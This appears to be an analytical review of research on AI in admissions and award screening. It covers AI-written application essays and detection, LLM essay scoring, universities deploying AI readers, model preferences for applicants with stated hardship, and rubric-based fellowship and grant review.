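AI made admissions essays easy to produce at the same time as it did job application letters. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tracks the change through 7,462 applications to a competitive public policy master's programme at an American university, submitted in six annual rounds from 2020 to 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline, so the first three rounds contain almost no AI writing. Each application included at least five essays of 250 to 500 words, a résumé, transcripts and three letters of recommendation.

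One AI evaluator, used only for research, scored the essays from all six years. Admissions officers decided who got in, so the study also shows how people responded to the same essays.

### A widely ignored ban

Applicants had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. To see how many complied, Isley and colleagues ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted only those it classed as AI-written with high confidence.

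| Year | Applicants with at least one flagged essay | Share of all essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 29.4% |

The very few flags in the first three years are almost certainly false alarms. A second detector, Pangram, flagged 45.9% of applicants in 2025, so whether a majority submitted a mainly AI-written essay depends on the detector. Both detectors probably miss some AI writing, and these counts exclude essays that mix human and AI text, which the programme also banned.

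In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones for AI use. AI use had little relation to test scores, so it wasn't concentrated among weaker applicants.

### Seven scores, weighted to match admissions officers

The evaluator, GPT-5-mini, scored each essay from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, using criteria that left little to interpretation. For grammar, an essay with at most one surface error earned 5, and one with 11 or more earned 1. The leadership score depended on whether the applicant named a specific future role and how many details they gave about it and their plans to reach it. A model can apply that rule consistently, but nobody can check details about a job the applicant doesn't have yet. An AI assistant can also supply as many of those details as a top score requires.

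To combine the seven scores into one, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them flagged as AI-written, from 1 ("much weaker" than a typical essay) to 6 ("much stronger"). They then used a regression to find the weights that best predicted these ratings. They left out 22 ratings where an officer thought the essay "very likely AI", because officers marked those essays so harshly. The weighted score therefore reflects the officers' preferences but is less affected by their suspicion of AI use.

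| Dimension | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | 0.48 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| Voice | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| Commitment to public service | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Style | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.11 | −0.13 to 0.34 |
| Leadership | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.20 |

An essay that gains one point each in grammar, style and clarity gains about 0.52 points overall. One that gains a point each in public service and leadership gains about 0.28. This difference doesn't show that officers care more about polish than about the applicant's record. Answering the question has the largest weight of all, though its confidence interval runs from near zero to 0.94, and a point of leadership may be much harder to earn than a point of grammar.

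The weighted scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, far above the 0.26 between Gemma and grant reviewers. Fitting the weights to the same essays used to measure the correlation inflated it, but a standard adjustment for seven weights and 100 essays lowers it only to about 0.67. As with the grant scores, this agreement doesn't show that either side checked the facts. The study also has no data on how admitted students later performed.

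### Better grammar, much the same substance

Essay scores rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of grammar, style and clarity. International applicants improved most, and by 2025 their gains on these three dimensions were roughly double those of domestic applicants, after adjusting for other differences between applicants. Because the gains remain after that adjustment, a stronger applicant pool probably doesn't explain them.

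The other four dimensions improved less. Scores for leadership, public service and answering the question started rising before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused those improvements.

Better wording seems to have raised scores across a whole applicant pool, since similar people submitted better prose and scored higher. This comparison isolates wording less well than an experiment that restyles one essay, because an AI assistant may also remind applicants to answer the question or mention a relevant job. Still, scores rose most on the dimensions that are least informative about whether someone would be good at public policy.

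### The drop in admissions

Higher essay scores did not help AI users get in. In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each essay flagged as AI-written was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower probability of admission before any adjustment. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. Isley and colleagues adjusted for nearly 400 characteristics with a method called double machine learning. One model uses the rest of the application to predict how many AI-written essays an applicant will submit, and another uses it to predict whether the programme will admit them. The method then tests whether people who submitted more AI-written essays than predicted got in less often than predicted.

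| Comparison | Change in admission probability per AI-written essay |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −7.7 points |
| Adjusted for the rest of the application | −1.5 points |
| Also adjusted for essay quality | −2.6 points |

AI users submitted 2.32 flagged essays on average, so the typical user's chances fell by about 3.5 points, or 6.0 after adjusting for quality.

The estimate grows in the last row because AI-written essays scored higher, and higher-scoring essays help applicants. The two adjusted figures suggest that better writing added about 1.1 points per essay and that something about AI use subtracted 2.6. If so, a university that relied on the AI evaluator's scores, without the officers' reaction to AI prose, might give AI users a small advantage instead of a small disadvantage.

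That calculation is rough because adjusting for essay quality can mean comparing applicants who differ in writing ability. Suppose two essays both score 4, but one applicant wrote alone and the other used AI and would have scored 3 without it. The first applicant is the better writer, and other parts of the file may show this in ways that the researchers' measures miss. An officer who prefers that applicant isn't necessarily penalising AI use. Isley and colleagues therefore treat the 1.5-point estimate as their main causal estimate.

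Even that estimate could reflect unmeasured differences between applicants. The adjustment covers grades, test scores, work experience and the strength of recommendations, so these probably don't explain much of what remains. Officers saw only the application file, so any other factor would have to be something they noticed there that the measures missed, such as an unusually convincing career. But language models extracted many of the measures from transcripts and letters, and any errors they made would leave the adjustment incomplete.

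Adjusting for the measured characteristics removed 6.2 of the 7.7 points. Unmeasured differences would remove the remaining 1.5 if they worked in the same direction and had a quarter as much influence.

The ban makes the cause harder to identify. An officer might mark down a suspected AI essay because it breaks the rules, because they learn little about the applicant from it, or because they dislike the prose. The programme ran no detection software and had no systematic way to enforce the ban, so any penalty depended on each officer's suspicion. Officers at a university that permits AI might behave differently. The admissions figures stop at 2024 because the programme overhauled its process after seeing the early results.

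### How well officers recognised AI writing

The officers also rated how likely it was that AI had written each of the same 100 essays, from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI"). One officer gave nearly every essay a 2. Isley and colleagues measured the officers' accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written essay was rated higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The officers scored 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.75.

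With this level of accuracy, officers would be wrong fairly often about real applications. GPTZero had flagged 67.8% of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale, and had classed as human 70.4% of those they placed on the human side. These figures imply that the officers suspected about 71% of the AI-written essays and 33% of the human ones. Half the essays in the experiment were AI-written, but only 21.9% were in the 2024 round. If officers had suspected essays at the same rates that year, fewer than four in ten of the essays they suspected would have been AI-written. They may have been less suspicious in ordinary work than in an experiment where they were asked about AI every time.

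Suspicion went with lower marks. After adjusting for the AI evaluator's quality score, the applicant's background and whether GPTZero had flagged the essay, each step up the suspicion scale went with a fall of 0.11 points in the officer's quality rating. From one end of the scale to the other, that comes to about 0.55 points on a six-point scale. GPTZero's own verdict made no detectable difference once the regression included the officers' suspicion. An applicant who writes unaided in a style that sounds like AI may therefore lose as much as one who used it. (The human evaluators in Ghana were milder and merely gave AI-generated answers a smaller bonus than GPT-4 did.)

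The AI evaluator also gave lower scores to the essays that officers thought "very likely" AI-written, though not as low as the officers did, so some of those essays probably were weak. An officer may mark an essay down because it seems hollow and suspect AI for the same reason. To separate the effect of suspicion from that of quality, an experimenter could give officers identical essays and randomly tell them that a person or an AI had written each one.

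### Grammar and content in AI essay scoring

Most research on AI essay scoring uses school and language-class essays. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the GPT and Llama families on 5,269 essays by American schoolchildren and by undergraduates learning English. The models had no special training and received the question, the rubric and the essay.

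The models agreed with teachers much less than teachers agreed with each other. On the American essays, two human markers' scores had a correlation of 0.72, while the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with those of one marker. Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones.

Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which models and human markers disagreed most. They found that models gave higher marks than humans did to short, thin essays that at least addressed the question, and lower marks to long, well-developed essays with small mistakes, which the models often mentioned in their comments. The human markers evidently didn't mind some errors, since every essay they gave the top mark contained at least one that grammar-checking software could detect, most often in spelling.

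Regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern even if the models had no such preferences. One teacher's marks correlate at 0.57 with the model's and at 0.72 with a second teacher's, so an essay two standard deviations above average on the first teacher's marks will on average be 1.14 above on the model's and 1.44 above on the second teacher's. The models' comments are better evidence that small errors mattered, but they come from selected cases inspected by hand. Mathew and colleagues say that existing datasets can't be used to test whether human markers forgive errors because the content is good.

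The models also differed in what they seemed to reward. On one set of essays, criticism of spelling, style and organisation best predicted GPT-3.5's scores, while praise for ideas best predicted GPT-4.1's. For GPT-5-mini, criticism of style and praise for ideas predicted scores about equally well. These results are based on the comments that accompanied each score, which may not reflect everything that influenced it.

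*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that AI graders were harsher on language than on cohesion or content. On 6,482 essays by English learners, the best model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, marked grammar 1.04 points lower than people did on a five-point scale, and conventions such as punctuation 1.05 points lower. It marked cohesion, meaning how well the parts of the text connect, only 0.12 points lower. On a second set of learners' essays, language scores were 0.50 points too low and content scores 0.18 points too high.

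A model can mark grammar harshly without giving it more weight in the ranking. If it takes one point off everyone's grammar score, the ranking stays the same. Grammar's effect on the ranking depends on how much the scores vary between essays, and Llama's grammar scores varied less than the human ones (a standard deviation of 0.54 against 0.69). Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating the average error from a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for it. That would make the marks fairer against a fixed pass mark but wouldn't change the order of essays on any single trait.

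*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* relates 16 features of 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students to the scores given by human raters and by Qwen, a Chinese language model. The two sets of overall scores were highly consistent, but Qwen put more weight on accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in the better essays. In Qwen's scoring, advanced vocabulary could make up for spelling and grammar mistakes. The human raters tolerated minor errors and cared more about content, but they also cared about how the essay looked, so presentation influenced both sets of scores in different ways.

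How a model is set up can matter as much as which model is used. GPT-5-mini's scores correlated with those of human markers at only 0.31 to 0.36 in Mathew and colleagues' tests, but at 0.70 with the admissions officers' ratings in Isley and colleagues' study. Isley and colleagues gave the model countable criteria, fitted the weights to the officers' ratings and compared the result with an average of several people's ratings. The essays also differed, so no single change explains the improvement.

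Markers of school essays are supposed to judge the writing. A grammar mark may be too strict, but it measures something the course teaches. An admissions essay is evidence about a person, such as what they have done, why they want to study and what hardship they have faced. Readers can learn very little about any of that from a spelling mistake. The public policy programme also had English test scores for many international applicants, so grammar in the essays partly repeated information it already had.

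A strict AI evaluator combined with a ban on AI writing would most disadvantage applicants who write English as a second language and obey the ban. Their essays would keep the small errors that others with the same experience and similar English remove with a chatbot.

### Universities that use AI to score essays

Virginia Tech has described its system in the most detail. In the application round that opened in August 2025, it replaced one of the two people who read each essay with an AI evaluator, according to Virginia Tech (2025). The human and the AI each score the essay on a 12-point scale, and if they differ by more than two points, a second person reads it. Under the old system, the two human readers had to differ by more than four points before a third read the essay.

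Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) say that the AI only confirms the human reader's score and makes no decisions. The university's own researchers, led by the psychologist Louis Hickman, developed the system and tested it for accuracy and fairness, but the announcement gives no error rates. The university received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Each applicant writes four short essays, according to Fortune (2025), so a similar number of applicants would write about 230,000. Using the AI would save nearly one human reading of each essay.

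In this arrangement, a biased AI evaluator mostly affects which essays are read again. If the gap between human and AI scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 18% of essays would need a second human reader. If the AI were also one point harsher than people on average, as a model strict about grammar might be, about 28% would. The extra reading takes university time but doesn't lower anyone's score by itself.

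The check could also protect an applicant whom a human reader wrongly suspects of using AI, if that reader marks the essay down by more than two points and the second reader doesn't share the suspicion. It doesn't help when the human and the AI both overrate a polished essay, because their scores match and no one reads the essay again.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill gives admissions officers information from AI alongside the application. After the university faced criticism, Fortune reported that the university's website says AI programs "provide data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained human evaluators assess every application comprehensively. "Data points" could mean anything from a count of grammar errors to a score for the whole essay. An officer can easily see what an error count leaves out, but an overall score is more likely to influence their own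 judgement.

At the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, an AI system is the first reader of the roughly 5,000 applications the school receives, according to *AI will now read your medical school application*, published by the Association of American Medical Colleges. An AI first reader can do more harm than Virginia Tech's AI second reader if people never see the applications it ranks low.

Other universities may follow. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Fortune that he had heard from several colleges that were interested in the technology but wary of a backlash. *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work* (Carapezza, 2026) reports concerns about privacy, transparency and equity. In September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce (2026) wrote about AI in admissions to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal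 programmes for Congress. The letter notes that some institutions publicly describe AI as only a supplement to human review. That description fits both Virginia Tech's second score and North Carolina's "data points", so applicants can't tell from it how much the AI affects their chances.

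## Hardship in simulated college admissions decisions

A poor upbringing might explain an applicant's modest test score, and many American colleges want to take that into account. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) asked four models to admit or reject invented applicants, some of whom were poor or the first in their family to attend college. The models usually favoured these disadvantaged applicants over others with similar academic performance, sometimes by a wide margin.

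### Thirty thousand invented applicants

The researchers gave each applicant a household income and generated the rest of the profile to match American data. Income had a correlation of about 0.4 with SAT scores and about 0.15 with school grades. Richer applicants were more likely to attend private schools and reported more activities, leadership roles and awards. Eligibility for an application fee waiver followed federal income limits, with some random errors added to imitate imperfect reporting.

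The finished profile had nine lines: grade average, SAT score, number of activities, number of leadership roles, number of awards, first-generation status, fee-waiver eligibility, type of school and ZIP code. It had no name or essay.

Each model played a member of the admissions committee at 60 real colleges. Twenty of the colleges accepted fewer than 15% of applicants, 20 accepted 15% to 30%, and 20 accepted 30% to 50%. The models were Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1, all small and now more than two years old.

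In the quick version, the model could answer only "admit" or "reject". Each model made 600,000 of these decisions with the college identified only by name and tier, and another 600,000 with its exact acceptance rate given. In the slower version, the model first had to explain its reasoning in up to five sentences. This version used a tenth as many cases and left out the exact rate.

The quick decisions were often unrealistic. At the most selective colleges, Nghiem and colleagues found that Mistral admitted 42.9% of applicants, Gemma 17.6%, Qwen 11.0% and Llama almost none. When given the exact acceptance rate, Gemma admitted only 3.6%, but Mistral's rate barely changed.

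### How much hardship counted

To separate the effect of each line, the researchers ran a regression that held constant the college's tier and the applicant's academic performance. They measured performance by sorting applicants into fifths on an index that gave most weight to grades and SAT scores and less to activities.

The results are odds ratios. If an applicant's chance of admission is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio of 2 doubles them. The table gives the ratios for quick decisions made without the exact acceptance rate and shows how each would change a 10% chance of admission.

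| Model | First-generation odds ratio | New chance | Fee-waiver odds ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.89 | 17% | 2.25 | 20% |
| Mistral | 5.75 | 39% | 2.04 | 18% |
| Qwen | 10.30 | 53% | 1.86 | 17% |

Llama is missing because it admitted too few people to analyse. When the models were given the exact acceptance rate, the first-generation ratios ranged from 3.12 to 6.96 and the fee-waiver ratios from 1.59 to 4.15.

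Moving up one quintile in academic performance multiplied the odds of admission by 2.45 to 2.94, depending on the model and prompt. Dividing the logarithm of a hardship's odds ratio by the logarithm of the odds ratio for academic performance expresses the hardship's effect in quintiles. In the quick decisions above, being first-generation raised the odds as much as moving up about 0.6 quintiles with Gemma, 1.6 with Mistral and 2.6 with Qwen.

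"Equal performance" here means falling in the same fifth. SAT scores rise with income, so the poorer applicants within a fifth probably had slightly weaker records. These figures may therefore slightly understate the preference at exactly equal performance.

The models favoured the two lines that state a disadvantage outright, but not every sign of a modest background. Applicants from richer ZIP codes had slightly better odds, and those from public schools had slightly worse odds. The models may have given no credit for a poor neighbourhood because the prompts told them not to assume anything that the profile left out.

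### One applicant to Amherst

One applicant had a grade average of 4.17 on a five-point scale, an SAT score of 1247, and one activity, with one leadership role and one award. The applicant was a first-generation student, qualified for a fee waiver, and attended a public school. They applied to Amherst College, which is in the most selective tier, and their academic performance was in the second-lowest fifth.

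Under the quick prompt, each model received those lines and returned one word. The four answers aren't in the paper, but Llama's was almost certainly "reject", since it admitted 0.0% of applicants at that tier.

When the models had to explain their decisions, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen admitted the applicant and Llama did not. Qwen cited the grades and SAT score as strengths and called the fee waiver and public school "positive factors". Gemma listed the lack of activities as a concern but described the leadership role and award as signs of initiative. Llama also counted the fee waiver in the applicant's favour, but concluded that the profile wouldn't stand out among Amherst's applicants.

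A second applicant in the same performance quintile had attended a private school and had neither marker of hardship. Only one of the four models, Qwen, admitted this applicant. Llama wrote that the applicant's background "may indicate a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values".

Hardship alone can't explain the different decisions, because the second applicant also had lower grades (3.73) and a lower SAT score (1139). A cleaner comparison would give the models the same profile twice and change only the two hardship lines.

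### When an explanation changed the decision

Asking for an explanation reversed some decisions. Changes from "reject" to "admit" were more common for poorer applicants and at the least selective colleges. Changes from "admit" to "reject" were most common at the most selective colleges and, except with Gemma, tended to be more common for richer applicants. Llama had rejected nearly everyone when it wasn't asked to explain, but admitted plausible numbers at each tier when it was.

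Nghiem and colleagues describe some of the changes as a "rescue" of weak applicants from poor backgrounds. To see how often the models reasoned this way, they had GPT-4o-mini label 60,000 explanations. It labeled 34.4% of them as using hardship to make up for a weak academic or extracurricular record. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o-mini also applied the label to Llama's explanation for rejecting the first Amherst applicant.

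The labels also suggest that the models treated the absence of hardship as a weakness. In about 46% of explanations about applicants who weren't first-generation, the models counted that against them. The models judged each applicant separately, so no quota forced this.

According to the paper's abstract, written reasoning amplifies the preference for poorer applicants. The regression results seem inconsistent with this, since the first-generation odds ratio fell for all three models with usable quick decisions (Qwen's went from 10.30 to 7.22). But the effect of academic performance also fell for Mistral and Qwen. Odds ratios shrink whenever decisions become noisier, so it is safer to compare hardship with performance within each version. The table again uses the published odds ratios to express the value of each marker in fifths of academic performance.

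| Model | First-generation, quick | First-generation, explained | Fee waiver, quick | Fee waiver, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Mistral | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama | – | 2.3 | – | 1.4 |

On this measure, all three models gave fee waivers more weight when they had to explain their decisions. Mistral also gave first-generation status much more weight, while Qwen gave it about the same weight and Gemma gave it less. The abstract is therefore mostly right about the relative weight of hardship, though Gemma is a partial exception.

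### Hardship as context and hardship as persuasion

A college may want its evaluator to behave somewhat like this. The College Board, which runs the SAT, recommends "holistic review", in which admissions staff weigh academic and personal qualities in the context of an applicant's circumstances. A test score of 1250 may be more impressive from someone who had no tutor. But colleges that report their criteria usually rate grades as "very important" and first-generation status as only "considered", so Qwen's bonus of 2.6 fifths looks too large. Marking someone down because their parents went to college is harder to defend under this guidance.

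A college can also check an applicant's hardship. Fee-waiver eligibility depends largely on household income, which it could confirm from financial records. First-generation status is harder to check because institutions define it differently, but it is still a factual claim.

These results don't show that the models respond to emotional appeals. A line that reads "ELIGIBLE FOR FEE WAIVER: Yes" has no story or tone, and a simple formula that added points for a fee waiver would produce the same kind of preference. Nghiem and colleagues varied the facts and kept the presentation the same. They note that a real application would also include essays.

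Testing emotional appeal would require at least four versions of the same hardship, told movingly or plainly, each with and without a document that confirms it. If the moving versions scored higher than the plain ones, the style of the telling would have raised the score. If the document made no difference, the evaluator would be giving an unsupported claim as much credit as a documented one.

No published experiment appears to have made either comparison in admissions, scholarships or hiring. None of the seven essay scores that Isley and colleagues used measures emotional force. The claim that AI evaluators reward emotional appeals when they select people is therefore largely untested.

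### Emotional stories in other decisions

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) reports the closest test. Eight models decided grade appeals, loan applications and the priority of emergency patients under explicit rules. In one case, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. One version adds a vivid story of hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of about the same length. The model should refuse the loan in both. A third version raises the credit score to 700, which should change the decision.

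Over 16,564 responses, emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). The main prompts told the models to ignore such stories, but removing that instruction made little difference. In the hardest version, Chun and Elkins also removed the rules against considering hardship and placed the story among the facts of the case. The approval rate rose by 2.4 points (interval −1.1 to 5.8). This rise could be chance, but the interval includes effects larger than the three points that Chun and Elkins treat as negligible.

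The grade appeals are the cases most similar to admissions, but they provide the weakest evidence. In two of the three, models responded correctly to changed evidence only 44% and 55% of the time, compared with at least 97% in the loan and medical cases. A model that often misses relevant evidence may ignore a sad story for the same reason. The neutral passages also left out the hardship, so the experiment did not compare two ways of describing it.

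Admissions also has few rules as clear as a minimum credit score. Chun and Elkins tested one grade appeal that required judgement: the model had to decide whether finishing 40% of an assignment was "substantial progress". The emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points on average (interval −1.5 to 17.9), with increases of 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. With about 40 decisions per model and many other comparisons in the paper, this is only a hint that stories matter more when the criteria are vague.

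Experiments on legal cases had similar results. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal in a war crimes case, independently varying the legal precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent and were unaffected by sympathy, whereas sympathy influenced the 31 American federal judges in an earlier version of the experiment. If admissions officers resemble those judges, an AI evaluator might be less influenced by sympathy than the people it replaces. But the sympathetic defendant had expressed regret and joined a reconciliation commission, while the other had ridiculed the court. The experiment therefore tested the effect of conduct, not storytelling, which the earlier evidence didn't test either. Sympathy was also legally irrelevant in that case, whereas hardship can be relevant to admissions.

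An emotional appeal can backfire too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models acted as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Adding the statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, but made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. The statements also added content, such as excuses and admissions about what had happened, so something other than the emotion may have changed the verdicts.

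Judgements of character may be easier to influence. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated people described as victims 0.5 to 1.9 points more moral than others on a nine-point scale. If a college asked an AI evaluator to score "character" or "resilience", the task would be closer to this than to a loan decision.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is the experiment most like a scholarship competition. Fourteen models judged 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and in one task they divided $10,000 among several people. Versions of a request had the same opening and closing, but the middle paragraph gave a different cause for the hardship. In the rent example, the person had been laid off, had quit, or had been fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Some versions of the drinking request also said that the person had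 started treatment.

The stated causes of applicants' hardship affected the models' decisions several times as much as names suggesting race or gender did, and in some comparisons about ten times as much. Applicants whose hardship was not their fault did better, much as they do with human judges. The models had no documents to check, so an applicant who had quit a job could have gained by claiming to have been laid off. Lukk varied what the applicants said had happened to them and kept the tone much the same, so this is evidence that models reward unverified claims of hardship, but not that they reward moving prose.

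The missing admissions experiment would be cheap to run. If about 20% of applicants are admitted, detecting a difference of three percentage points between two versions takes roughly 2,800 decisions on each version, or 11,200 for all four. Chun and Elkins paid $5.35 for their 16,564 responses, although full essays would cost more. Most of the work would be writing hundreds of pairs of essays that describe the same hardship in different ways, and checking that the moving version adds no facts.

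## Fellowship and award screening with rubrics that ask for evidence

A rubric that lists the evidence to look for can keep an AI evaluator from rewarding fine prose. Purdue University used one for its 2026 Summer Undergraduate Research Fellowships, and a grant-review system called SAGE goes further by splitting a funder's rubric into 228 separate checks. Both make it easier to see why an application got its score, but neither can confirm that the applicant's claims are true.

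### Purdue's six scores

*Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how Purdue used fixed eligibility rules to cut about 3,000 applications to about 1,200. For example, applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.2, an interest in graduate school and a statement of purpose of at least 450 words.

GPT-5.2 then scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six criteria: motivation, initiative, understanding of the programme, career direction, reflection on challenges, and problem solving. For every score, it had to give positive and negative reasons and quote passages from the statement to support them. Scoring the batch took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

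Purdue's 2024 rubric, written for human readers, gave the top mark for motivation to applicants with "contagious enthusiasm". The team found that models scored better when each level described something observable. The table paraphrases the change for initiative:

| Score | 2024 rubric | 2026 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes easy opportunities but makes little effort to find advanced ones | Has done at least one thing outside required coursework |
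| 2 | Takes initiative within the limits of their college, such as working in a campus laboratory | Looks for opportunities by networking or through competitive applications |
| 3 | Shows resourcefulness and determination, for example through ongoing research or, at a small college, a self-driven project | Seeks opportunities outside their own institution |

Style matters less under the new descriptions, because an applicant can't earn a 3 for initiative just by sounding determined. But the descriptions also leave out context, so a student with two years of research in a campus laboratory, who could earn a 3 under the old rubric, might get only a 1 under the new one.

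Some other criteria still reward presentation. The top mark for motivation requires "clear enthusiasm", and the top mark for reflection requires a prolonged personal challenge "due to societal issues", so an applicant with a comfortable upbringing can hardly earn it. Applicants can earn another six of the 18 points by mentioning the programme's professional development opportunities, naming a Purdue department and describing the graduate degree they want, all of which a chatbot could write without knowing anything about the applicant's past.

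Aggarwal and colleagues report no figure for agreement between the model and staff. The programme coordinator scored about nine statements. The team gave these to the model as examples and adjusted the prompt until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. That match shows only that the tuning worked on those statements. A proper test would use statements the team had set aside before tuning.

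They did measure how far GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o differed from one another. For statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or above, the highest and lowest of the three totals differed by about two points or less on average. For statements it scored below 10, the average gap was at least four points. The team thinks weak statements leave more room for interpretation. But GPT-4o was also more lenient with weak statements, which would produce the same pattern even if the statements were clear.

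The coordinator worked through the applicants in order of total score and made the shortlist in about four hours. That averages 12 seconds for each of the 1,200 people, so the coordinator must have relied heavily on the quoted passages, the ranking or both. Aggarwal and colleagues say the quotations, which they call the most valuable design choice for human review, let the coordinator confirm a score without rereading the whole statement.

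### One record in SAGE

Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested their system on 35 applications to a foundation that funds non-profit projects. SAGE divides the foundation's eight criteria into 37 subcriteria and then into 228 "aspects", each a concrete check. The paper includes a simplified, invented record for one aspect of the budget, which SAGE would produce roughly like this:

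1. Software gathers the parts of the application that bear on the budget, and tells the model if an expected section or attachment is missing.
2. The model receives the check, which is whether the costs are linked to the planned activities and the number of people the project will serve.
3. Under "evidence", it writes that the budget mentions staff costs and activity materials but doesn't justify the cost per unit.
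4. It judges the aspect "partially supported", because the budget fits the plan but the cost assumptions are not fully verifiable.
5. It recommends asking the applicant to explain the unit costs and the expected number of participants.
6. A human expert confirms or disputes the record, corrects the evidence or changes the score.

This is more useful than a remark such as "the budget is reasonable", because an expert can see what is missing and ask for it. However, the evidence in this example is a summary, so somebody has to read the budget to confirm it. Purdue's model had to quote directly, and software can confirm that a quotation appears in an application by searching for it.

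SAGE then combines the records into a weighted average for each criterion. The 228 aspects are divided among eight criteria, or about 28 each. If they all counted equally, failing one completely would lower the criterion's score by about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, and rounding would often remove even that. An impossible budget line could therefore be in the records but barely affect the score, so a funder would need a separate rule for flaws that should disqualify a proposal.

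Varapaev and colleagues compared SAGE with two sets of human reviews. The first came from the original competition, before SAGE had run. For the second, the foundation's reviewers read SAGE's drafts and then scored the same applications again. The team also compared the second set with a simpler system that used one prompt for each main criterion. The version of kappa used here penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

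| Measure | SAGE and original reviews | SAGE and second reviews | Simpler prompts and second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Average error (points out of 5) | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Average excess over human score | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The comparison with simpler prompts unfairly favours SAGE, because the reviewers had read SAGE's drafts but not the simpler system's. If the drafts influenced the reviewers' scores even slightly, that would be enough to explain the improvement. If SAGE's scores and a reviewer's independent scores correlate at 0.41 and have the same spread, the correlation rises to 0.61 when the reviewer's scores move a little under a quarter of the way towards SAGE's. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.41 is for whole applications and the 0.61 is for single criteria. The simpler system also lacked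 SAGE's summaries of attachments and links. Splitting the rubric into small checks may well help, as section-by-section review did for planted flaws, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

The independent figure of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.49) is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how well the original reviewers agreed with each other.

A language model extracted 1,584 claims from SAGE's comments and compared them with comments from the second round of reviews. The reviewers' comments supported 51% of the claims, disputed 19% and didn't address the other 30%. Varapaev and colleagues then read the disputed comments and found recurring mistakes. SAGE sometimes referred to a document or partnership that wasn't in the material it had, or misread budget shares and participant numbers. It also sometimes gave a project's intentions more weight than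 the evidence submitted for them, a mistake that would benefit a confident applicant.

### A false claim that earns full marks

Suppose two students apply to Purdue. One truthfully writes, "I have spent two years testing alloys in a laboratory at my own college." The other falsely writes, "After a competitive national selection, I spent last summer testing alloys at a laboratory in another state."

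Under the 2026 rubric for initiative, the honest student probably gets a 1 and the dishonest student, who has weaker facts, gets a 3, even though everyone follows the procedure correctly. The model quotes the dishonest student's sentence about the laboratory in another state, software could confirm that the sentence is in the statement, and the coordinator can see that it fits the description of a 3.

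| What the evaluator has | What could expose the invented summer |
|---|---|
| The statement alone | A contradiction, such as a mention of working at home all that summer |
| The statement, a CV and a transcript | A CV that omits the laboratory, or a summer course on the same dates |
| An outside source | The laboratory has no record of the student |

A careful liar would avoid contradictions and add the laboratory to the CV, so only checking with an outside source would reliably catch the lie. Purdue would only need to check finalists, not all 1,200 applicants. Checking one important claim for each of 100 finalists at five minutes per check would take about eight hours, twice as long as the coordinator spent on the whole review.

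SAGE reads a fuller set of documents, so it is more likely to detect a mismatch between a budget and a plan. But the applicant supplies those documents too. If a charity invents a partnership with a school and attaches a fake letter of support, SAGE can cite the letter as evidence, and someone at the foundation would have to call the school to discover the fabrication.

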